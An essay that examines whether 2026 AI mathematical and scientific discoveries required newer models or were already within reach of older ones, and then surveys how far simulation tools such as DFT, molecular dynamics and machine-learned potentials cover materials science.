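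If mathematicians tried hard to solve a problem with earlier models and failed, and somebody solves it a few weeks after a better model comes out, the older models were probably the obstacle. If somebody instead gets a new result from a model that has been on sale for a year, the model could probably have produced it all along, so the result was part of the capability overhang.

Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because people working on hard problems mostly use the newest model they can get. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, followed by GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and, in mid-November, GPT-6.2, or about one new model every ten weeks. Someone who always switched to the latest one would be using a model about five weeks old on average. All their discoveries would come soon after a release, even if GPT-5.5 could have made them all.

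The timing is much stronger evidence if older models had already failed. Suppose an older model either can't solve a problem or would succeed in 10% of attempts, and that both are equally likely at first. After ten failed attempts, the probability that it can't solve the problem is 74%, and after 50 it is more than 99%.

People seldom report their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take this complaint from a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao, along with three others: companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what they spent, it is unclear how much mathematicians guided the model, and parts of a solution may already have been in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that hardly anyone tries different models on the same problems. Attention and spending also increase around a release, since a company with a new model to promote has good reason to spend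 heavily on famous problems that month.

These are the main cases from 2026. Several of the checks used Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

| Result | Announced | Model | Human part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 solved | January | GPT-5.2 Pro, public for under a month | Two hobbyists chose the problem and the prompts | Another AI tool certified the proof |
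| Unit distance conjecture disproved | 20 May | Internal OpenAI model | Staff ran it on a collection of Erdős problems | Outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved in three dimensions | 19 July | Claude Fable 5, public for 40 days | One mathematician suggested the question, another used the model | Short calculation, then formal proofs |
| Better bound on the zeros of the zeta function | 10 August | Internal Claude model | A non-mathematician set the task and encouraged the model | Two Anthropic mathematicians, then Lean |
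| Erdős problems 74 and 126 solved | 1 September | GPT-6 Astra, before release | None during the attempts | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes problem solved | 8 September | Internal OpenAI model | Disputed | Lean |
| Enzyme system resembling CRISPR | 23 September | About 950 Claude agents | Disputed | Function still unknown in early October |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | 20 November | Claude, over several months | Expert guidance | Lean, with independent checks |
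| Invariant subspace problem solved | 2 December | Internal Anthropic model | Unclear | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |

### Hobbyists and the Erdős problems

The earliest of these cases owed a lot to people paying attention to the problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, put his catalogue of Erdős problems online in 2023 and added a comment section in August 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

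On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, which the pair believed was the first solution a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. By 4 January, the pair had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

GPT-5.2 was less than a month old when Barreto and Price used it, so the new model may have made the difference, but their prompting may have too. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. The same approach might have worked on GPT-5 or GPT-5.1.

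Bloom says that mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems AI solved in this period until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He was surprised that most of the early results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, since AI companies had better models and far more money. In those months, willingness to go through the list of problems seems to have mattered more than having the strongest model.

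The companies' own tests on hundreds of problems from the list give some idea of how many attempts fail. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom had marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom note that these nine were formal statements drawn from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four.

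The models themselves also appear to have improved that spring. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, written on 8 May, two weeks after OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. He says this led him to raise his estimate of such models by a fairly large amount. This is an expert's impression rather than a controlled comparison, but he had been following the earlier results and had not expected this one.

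### Two models and one disproof

The unit distance problem was much harder and better known. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the answer is at most *n^(1 + o(1))*, where *o(1)* shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by showing that, for some fixed *δ* above zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least *n^(1 + δ)* such pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

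The construction uses old tools from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers. Nobody had successfully applied that field to this problem before. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues rewrote the proof in a short form that people could check, and traced its crucial ideas to earlier papers by human mathematicians. OpenAI says the model was a general one that nobody had aimed at this problem in particular, and that staff were running it on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the disproof came from a straightforward query.

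The mathematician Xiao Ma later got the same disproof from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. This weakens the evidence that a new level of ability had arrived. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, goes through the transcript and finds few hints. Ma told the model that someone had already disproved the conjecture, asked for a few profound ideas, and then had it develop one of them. The essay argues that companies should routinely run existing models as controls, since otherwise a discovery might only reflect a long search or better prompting.

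Ma's hint to the model was that the problem had a solution and that the answer was no. Someone who didn't know the answer could still give the model this hint by running it twice, saying once that the conjecture has been proved and once that it has been disproved. Barreto and Price had already found that slight deception of this kind helps.

But Ma also knew which problem to work on. Someone trying the same method without knowing that would have had to go through the whole list. In August 2026 it had 652 open problems. Two runs on each, at $300 a run, would cost about $390,000, which a company could afford but a hobbyist could not. People would then have to check up to 1,304 supposed solutions, most of them wrong.

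OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier, which fits both sides' evidence. The rerun shows that the discovery did not have to wait for the unreleased model. It might still have had to wait for GPT-5.5, which was less than four weeks old when OpenAI made its announcement. According to The Intrinsic Perspective, nobody knows whether GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.3 could have made the discovery.

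### Giving several models the same problem

Rerunning a problem on older models is the cleanest test of whether the discovery needed a newer one. The older models' training ended before the discovery, so they can't have memorised it, and without web access they can't look it up. A researcher could run the test years later if the company still offers the model.

One early rerun ended like Ma's. Epoch AI keeps a benchmark of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. The first one AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who, according to Human Progress, had failed several times to prove it. After Epoch finished a general scaffold for the benchmark, several other models solved the problem too. By the end of July 2026, though, AI had solved only three of the benchmark's 50 problems, according to Stewart.

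Researchers can also test how much of a human discovery a model can reproduce. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) used a paper on convex optimisation whose first version had a weaker result than its second. Given the first version, GPT-5 got about halfway to the stronger result. Giving that version to each successive model would show roughly when models became able to get all the way.

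*FrontierMath Erdős* is the closest thing to a proper experiment on unsolved problems. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and interesting enough for a human solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture in the same scaffold, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt. They had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

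A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none. If anything, the budget favoured GPT-5.6 Sol over GPT-6 Astra, which cost about twice as much per token and so could use only about half as many tokens for the same money.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. This brought its total to five:

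| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Luck is very unlikely to explain the first two rows. Problem 74 concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of infinitely many points joined by lines, coloured so that joined points differ. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even though every finite part of it is very close to needing only two. GPT-6 Astra proved that if "very close" is strict enough, three colours always suffice. Its six solutions seem to contain three different arguments, so it could reach the answer in more than one way.

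The evidence about the other four models is thinner. Each made one attempt at problem 74 and one at problem 126, and all eight attempts failed. That would happen only 1 time in 256 if each attempt had a 50% chance of success, but 43% of the time if each had a 10% chance. With a 10% chance, 22 attempts at one problem would probably produce at least one success, and they would cost $6,600. The extra attempts all went to GPT-6 Astra, whose runs cost more than $220,000 in total. Spending even a tenth of that on GPT-5.6 Sol would have shown much more clearly whether problems 74 and 126 had to wait for a newer model.

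The models also had to write their proofs in Lean, which can take more work than finding them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. An older model might therefore have found a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it. GPT-6 Astra may be better at mathematics, at Lean, or both.

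Even so, this is the best evidence so far that some discoveries had to wait, at least at a given price. It also suggests that such discoveries are few. Adamczewski and Bloom completed 172 attempts with GPT-6 Astra on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded.

### The Jacobian counterexample

Claude Fable 5 solved nothing on Bloom's list, but it had already helped to settle a much more famous question, the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables. Its determinant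 is always −2, but it sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

Checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes minutes. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao explains why finding it was so much harder. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and 1,329 coefficients must all be zero for the determinant to be constant. The map's three polynomials, each in three variables, have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the counterexample. He later explained the map in terms of multiplying simple polynomials, which makes most of the cancellations less surprising.

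Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so the model had been public for 40 days. Alpöge, as an employee, may have had it for longer. The problem was famous and easy to state, and people had been giving famous problems to language models for months. Someone had very likely tried this one on an earlier model, and that likelihood is stronger evidence of a real gain in ability than the dates are.

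Two other explanations are hard to rule out, and the first is the choice of question. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with separate proof software. Their paper, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, notes that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Most people who tried the conjecture probably asked for a proof, which no model could have found because the conjecture is false.

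The other is the prompt. Alpöge had not disclosed it or the model's output when Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* described the case. Three weeks later, Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that the prompt had included encouragement. Running the same prompt many times on an older Claude, without web access, would be an inexpensive way to find out how much the new model contributed.

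### Two results about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note by the independent evaluator METR, refers to "Anthropic's Riemann result". This is a result that Anthropic published on 10 August, not the proof of the hypothesis, which Alpöge did not announce until November.

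In that earlier work, an unreleased version of Claude showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked.

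Sumner told it to try again. This time it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Two copies developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 looked for new ideas and found none, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The result combined recent work by four mathematicians with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

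Both sessions used the same model, so a better model can't explain why the second session succeeded. The extra effort, the encouragement or luck must have made the difference. If Anthropic had stopped after 650 failures, a reasonable observer would have concluded that the problem needed a stronger model.

Experts were clear that this was not a step towards proving the hypothesis. The number theorist James Maynard, quoted by TechSpot, saw "no pathway" from such approaches to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution. They may well have been right about the method, since the proof that Alpöge announced 102 days later seems to work differently. The August argument uses an inequality from linear algebra to compare the zeros on and off the line. According to a draft explanation by the number theorist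 Michael Rubinstein, the main step of the November proof is an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes.

The human contribution also differed. Alpöge had been interested in the problem since he was a student. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he began with an easier setting and steered the work towards one that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who compared Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

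How Alpöge and Claude found the proof gives no reason to doubt it, because the check doesn't depend on that. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines of Lean, and had a second, independently written program check the theorems. Neither check found an error. Understanding the proof will take longer. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's draft explanation ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements that it did not fully prove.

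This proof is hard to tie to a particular model release. Anthropic replaced its best public model more than once in the second half of 2026, so Alpöge may have used several versions over those months. The last one may have supplied something the earlier ones could not, or an expert as persistent as Alpöge might have got the proof from an earlier version.

If guidance was the limiting factor, the result is encouraging for discovery with a fixed model, because people can learn to guide the same model better. Progress would then also depend on how many leading mathematicians are willing to spend months on one problem.

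### How much can a person's hint be worth?

METR's note points out that even when a prompt is generic, people may have used expert knowledge to choose the problem, train the model or verify the solution. In the Erdős cases, Bloom had spent years deciding what each ambiguous question ought to mean. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, and relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who can.

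The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how valuable a hint might be. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, one of which is whether the solutions to these equations always stay well behaved. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that they do not always do so. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Alpöge on the equations. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains that their work built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

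Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Whoever is right, the case makes it harder to tell from the timing whether the discovery had to wait for a newer model. A one-sentence tip about which of a hundred possible methods is promising could save a model 99% of its search. Two groups also got so far at about the same time, which suggests that the problem had become easier to solve, partly through human work.

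The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, presented in a five-page paper signed by Claude. Anthropic's researchers and computer proof checkers confirmed the argument. Because the problem is old and well known and the counterexample is short, it would be ideal for a rerun on public models, but there has been little time for one since Anthropic posted the paper on 2 December.

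### An enzyme system and the limits of dating

The only biological case is the weakest evidence for either answer. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found something new after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes it as a pattern of repeats around an already known enzyme. Anthropic compared it to the patterns that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology. Some biologists were annoyed, and one wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. By early October, nobody knew what this genetic system does.

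Researchers in Copenhagen also had an earlier claim to the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the university there, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

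If Mestre is right about the overlap, the finding did not have to wait for 950 agents, since a human team already had it. The Copenhagen researchers had also used Claude in some way, though, so the example doesn't clearly show that people could have made the finding without AI. The agents may still have been much faster, but a 21-hour search saves little time if working out what the enzyme does takes two years.

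The mathematical cases may not apply to laboratory science, partly because proofs are quick to check. Mathematicians can try a problem on several models and soon learn which ones succeed. METR observes that where a single number does measure discovery, the results are generally easy to validate. The record of AI discoveries therefore over-represents fields where it is easy to try a problem again, which are also the fields where an older model can catch up.

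Slow validation also makes it harder to tell which discoveries needed a newer model. Suppose a model proposes a drug target and experiments take 18 months to confirm it. If a new generation came out every ten weeks, the model would be seven generations old by then, and the result would look like overhang even if no earlier model could have made the proposal. Researchers would have to date the discovery from the proposal rather than the confirmation, and keep a record of every proposal that failed.

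Reruns with an older model are also harder to interpret in biology than in mathematics. If the older model suggests a different enzyme from the one Claude's agents found, no program can check whether it is worse. A laboratory has to test it, and laboratories rarely spend money testing suggestions from obsolete models. It is also harder to establish that a biological result is new, because another laboratory may have had the same result for a year without publishing it. Mathematicians can search most of the relevant literature for an earlier proof, as other users did within hours for problem 333.

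## How much of physical science can existing tools calculate?

Chemists can often calculate some properties of a new material before anyone makes it, whereas biologists usually have to test an unfamiliar enzyme. Computers can solve the equations behind physics and chemistry, at least approximately, and people have spent decades writing software to do so. Existing tools may therefore already cover much of physical science. If they do, a freeze on new general models would do little to slow these fields.

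In its strongest form, the claim would be that for most questions about ordinary matter, someone with today's software and models can calculate an answer good enough to act on. Nobody seems to have defended it in quite those words. Du comes close in *The Scientist and the Simulator*. She agrees that anyone who encoded the fundamental laws and had enough computing power could simulate everything, but adds that this helps less than one would like, because modelling atoms soon takes too much computing power. The think tank IFP makes a narrower claim, that robust theories already exist for predicting the properties of materials, and names making the materials as the bottleneck.

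"Cover" could mean four things here:

1. Physicists know the laws that govern the field.
2. Methods exist for calculating what those laws imply.
3. Somebody has trained a specialised scientific model for the field.
4. A language model can run these tools without help.

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists knew the laws behind a large part of physics and all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the exact equations were much too complicated to solve. He therefore wanted physicists to develop practical approximations.

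The wave function is difficult to calculate because it describes all the electrons in a material together and depends on three coordinates for each of them. Storing its value at 10 points along every coordinate would take 10³ᴺ numbers for *N* electrons. A water molecule has 10 electrons, so it would need 10³⁰ numbers, far more than all the world's computers can hold. Cleverer methods can handle larger systems, but Du puts their limit at tens of atoms.

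### Calculating where the electrons are

The usual approximation is *density functional theory*, or DFT. It replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. The same coarse grid would need 1,000 numbers instead of 10³⁰. For a density *n*, the energy of the electrons is

*E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + J[n] + X[n]*

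*T* is the kinetic energy that the electrons would have if they did not interact, *V* is their attraction to the nuclei, and *J* is the ordinary electrical repulsion within the cloud of charge. *X* contains everything else, such as the effect of electrons tending to stay apart. An exact *X* exists, but nobody knows a usable formula for it, so researchers choose an approximation, called a functional.

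The software starts with a guess at the electron density, calculates how electrons would arrange themselves in response, and repeats the calculation with the new density until the density stops changing. This is practical for up to hundreds of atoms. The time a standard calculation takes grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take about 1,000 times as long.

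DFT's accuracy depends on the question. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical error in a compound's energy of formation at tens of meV per atom. (An meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, the usual unit for the energy of electrons.) An error of that size can matter when predicting whether a compound is stable. A compound is stable only if no mixture of other substances with the same overall composition has lower energy, in which case materials scientists say it lies on the *convex hull*. The margin that keeps it there is often only tens of meV per atom too.

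In an example from Pires and colleagues, DFT predicts that Ba₄ZrS₆, a compound nobody has reported, is stable, and that its existence makes Ba₂ZrS₄ slightly unstable, although chemists have made Ba₂ZrS₄. The reaction that decides between the two releases 18 meV per atom. For sulfides, calculated and measured formation energies typically differ by 83 meV per atom. If the error in this reaction followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, DFT would get the reaction's direction right 59% of the time. Errors in similar compounds partly cancel, so the true odds are probably better, but it would take an experiment to find out.

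DFT has more trouble with band gaps. A material's band gap is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, and it determines which light a solar cell can absorb. For the compound Sr₂ZnP₂, the common functional PBE gives a gap of 0.80 electronvolts, while two more accurate but slower ones give between 1.5 and 1.64. A solar cell with a single absorbing layer works best with a gap of about 1.34, so PBE would wrongly put this compound below the best value instead of above it.

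titotal, in *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, warns that even the best functionals can miss a band gap by 10% or more, and that nobody can tell in advance when they will. titotal, a blogger with a PhD in the field, also points out that most calculations describe a pure crystal at absolute zero.

Machine learning has not yet removed the approximation. In 2021, Google DeepMind published a functional that it had trained on data. According to titotal, another group then tried it on a wider set of materials and got fairly accurate results for about 70% of them, but the calculations for the other 30% did not converge.

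### Following the atoms

*Molecular dynamics* simulates how atoms move. The software calculates the force on every atom, moves each one slightly according to Newton's laws, and repeats. A step usually covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one microsecond takes about a billion steps.

Calculating forces with DFT would make each step very slow, so most simulations use a *force field*, a set of simple formulas that treat a chemical bond rather like a spring. This makes it practical to simulate millions of atoms, but ordinary force fields can't describe reactions in which bonds break, and somebody has to choose their many parameters well.

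*Machine-learned interatomic potentials* give much of the accuracy of DFT with much less computation. Researchers run many DFT calculations, then train a specialised model on the results to predict the energy and forces from the positions of the atoms. Tuga-FF, the potential that Pires and colleagues use, finds a crystal's preferred arrangement in seconds. Its energies differ from those of DFT by 13.6 meV per atom on average, and by 21 meV per atom at 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure.

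| Method | What it calculates | Practical size | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | Electron density, and from it energies, forces and band gaps | Hundreds of atoms | Band gaps, close contests between compounds, heat and disorder |
| Molecular dynamics with a force field | Motion of atoms | Millions of atoms | Reactions, slow processes, badly chosen parameters |
| Machine-learned potential | Energies and forces | Far more atoms than DFT | Materials unlike its training data, and wherever the DFT behind it was wrong |

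These potentials may be the clearest success of AI in the field. At a conference that titotal attended, all three professors on a panel about AI named them as a promising use. A review that titotal quotes describes simulating molecules such as aspirin on a laptop, far more accurately than DFT, after a couple of hundred computationally demanding reference calculations. Potentials trained on DFT, however, can only approach DFT's accuracy, so Tuga-FF's error of 13.6 meV is in addition to DFT's own error.

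### Weather, and why plasma is harder

Weather forecasting comes closest to the strongest form of the claim, and the advances described here did not require a language model. Physicists know the laws of moving air and water, and Du credits programs based on them with extending reliable forecasts from one day to seven. In 2023, Google DeepMind's specialised model GraphCast forecast more accurately than the leading European physics-based system. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while the older system needed hours on a supercomputer. IFP estimates that training a later model, GenCast, cost about $10,000.

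Forecasters also had unusually good data. GraphCast and GenCast were trained on ERA5, a public record that combines decades of observations with a physical model of the atmosphere, and forecasters can check each new forecast against the actual weather within days. Few other fields have a comparable record or can test their predictions so quickly.

Even here, chaos in the atmosphere sets a limit that better models can't remove, because small errors in today's measurements grow. If those errors doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend the useful forecast by only 6.6 days (2 × log₂ 10). IFP adds that forecasts from two weeks to two months ahead remain difficult because they depend on poorly understood links between the air, the oceans and the upper atmosphere.

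Fusion researchers also know the relevant laws and have tried to copy this success. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) describes several specialised models that replace slow simulations of plasma, the hot charged gas in a reactor. Most use an architecture that handles a reactor's complicated shape badly. They also predict each step from the last, so errors build up, and nothing forces them to conserve the quantities that real plasma conserves. The National Academies consider them important first steps, but not yet comparable to the weather models.

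### Millions of predicted crystals

In materials science, specialised models have predicted far more materials than anyone can make. Google DeepMind's *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) presented GNoME, a system that proposes crystal structures, estimates which are stable and checks the promising ones with DFT. The results become training data for the next round. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that appeared stable relative to those in the Materials Project, an existing database. Many of them were unstable relative to other new structures, which left 381,000 on the updated convex hull. Later discoveries may displace some of those as well.

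The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence that its entries were at once new, credible and useful, according to the review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). titotal is less critical and considers a large, quickly produced but unreliable list a reasonable start if people then filter it with slower methods.

People often confuse this dispute with another one about the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, also from 2023, describes how the lab's robots prepare powders and how its software interprets the X-ray patterns of the products and uses the results to choose the next recipe. The paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

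*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. About two thirds were probably known materials in which two elements share the same sites at random, whereas the prediction had assigned each element its own sites. Most of the others had already appeared in the literature. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* later reported that a search of an existing crystal database, which took a few seconds, found close geometric matches for all 43 of the A-Lab's products, including partial successes.

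In January 2026, the A-Lab's researchers published a correction explaining that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. When they reanalysed the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. The A-Lab therefore seems to have made most of its targets, if partly disordered versions count, but this is no longer evidence that it discovered dozens of materials.

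Later attempts have had similar problems. MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, generated a structure for a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but the disordered form that researchers then made had been known since 1971. Another group made seven of 16 targets taken from databases and found that six of the seven were already in the literature. No GNoME crystal is clearly in commercial use yet.

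### Thirty-four attempts

Di Gianluca and colleagues ran one of the few broad tests of such predictions. They chose 34 compounds, each made of three elements, that at least one large database listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the results with X-rays. Eight formed an ordered structure at the right composition, though two of these did not have the arrangement predicted to be most stable. Three of the eight had already been reported, which left three entirely new compounds and two partly new results.

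Of the other 26 samples, 11 had separated into several substances and 11 were disordered mixtures. The researchers could not identify what had formed in the remaining four. Also, of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

Applying a simple filter from the start would have raised the hit rate from 24% to 73%. Eleven of the 34 targets were below the hull in one particular database, had a low predicted probability of disorder, and were stable against small vibrations of their atoms. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. The filter needs no new DFT calculations, since a small neural network predicts the disorder and a machine-learned potential checks the vibrations. The researchers derived the filter from the same 34 results, so it still needs testing on new targets, but it is a good example of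 capability overhang in specialised tools.

Other success rates range from zero to nearly perfect. One group attempted 15 sulfides and selenides, and none formed. Another attempted 16 compounds from a single well-understood chemical family and made 15. Its best products had calculated margins of at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the median for the eight compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made. DFT's errors matter much less when the margin is that large.

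### Disorder, interfaces and missing data

Standard DFT databases represent crystals as repeating patterns in which each element has its own sites. But about half the entries in the main database of measured inorganic crystals contain some kind of disorder, which becomes more favourable as temperature rises. When two elements share their sites equally, for example, mixing lowers the free energy by *f k T ln 2* per atom, where *f* is the share of atoms on those sites, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature.

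In SrSnS₂, for example, half the atoms are strontium or tin. If those two mixed freely at 1,000 kelvin, the entropy of mixing would lower the free energy by about 30 meV per atom. Making the ordered compound from its two simpler sulfides would release only 6 meV per atom. A furnace would therefore probably produce a random mixture, even though the database lists the ordered compound as stable.

Interfaces are also hard to model. A piece of metal consists of many small crystals, and its strength depends on their size, their orientation and the defects between them. A DFT calculation on a few hundred atoms cannot include this microstructure, and IFP regards linking it to a material's properties as the bottleneck in developing structural materials.

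Andrew White, who used to build molecular dynamics simulations and co-founded Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, goes further. In the notes to Latent Space's *Automating Science*, White calls molecular dynamics and DFT overrated because "they don't model the world correctly". To reproduce how water behaves at room temperature, for instance, researchers set the simulation to 330 kelvin (57 °C). Real catalysts, with their impurities and boundaries between crystals, are too complicated for DFT.

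White's other example is protein folding. The company D. E. Shaw Research designed its own chips to simulate molecules, and White expected that folding even one protein a day would require such machines. AlphaFold later did it on a desktop graphics chip.

The water example is a serious objection to the idea that researchers can calculate everything from first principles. They know that 330 kelvin is the right setting because they have measured real water, and they would have no such correction for a liquid that nobody had made. Simulation can still help rule out bad candidates, as the filter for the 34 compounds suggests. AlphaFold's success supports replacing simulation with data where suitable data exist. It learned from large collections of genetic sequences and from measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, which scientists have been adding to since 1971.

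Materials science has no equivalent to protein sequence data. A protein's amino acid sequence mostly determines its shape under normal conditions, so a long list of sequences is very informative. A chemical formula determines much less, because the same ingredients can produce different materials depending on how people heat, cool or press them. Du sees less of a problem because DFT can produce training data for materials automatically. DFT can do this for the properties of ideal crystals, but it can't produce a record of which recipes worked.

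Published papers can't fill this gap, for the reasons Bisht and colleagues gave. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) adds that some factors critical to making an inorganic material may be unknown. Its researchers had earlier found new superconductors, and they say uniformly collected experimental data was central to that success.

### Language models at the controls

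One reply to White is that a language model can use an imperfect simulation sensibly, as a good chemist does. In *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, cwagen argues that simulators let an agent check its reasoning. Language models work mostly with text and have trouble with three-dimensional shapes. An agent may conclude that a molecule fits into a pocket on a protein, but a quick docking calculation, which tries to place the molecule in the pocket, can show that it is too big. A dedicated tool also needs much less computation than a language model to reach the same number. cwagen develops simulation tools for a living and admits to being biased.

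An agent that could run these tools reliably would save people a lot of training. Chemistry World quotes an estimate that researchers in materials simulation may spend two or three years learning to run even one high-quality calculation.

Agents' success depends heavily on the scaffold and the kind of calculation. *AutoDFT* (2026), a scaffold that revises its plan as results come in, completed 94.1% of 34 DFT tasks with GPT-5.2. In *LatticeMind* (2026), language models without such a scaffold failed nearly all of 44 cases on the DFT program RESCU. The tasks and software differed, so comparing these results doesn't measure exactly how much a scaffold adds, but a frozen model needs one for this work.

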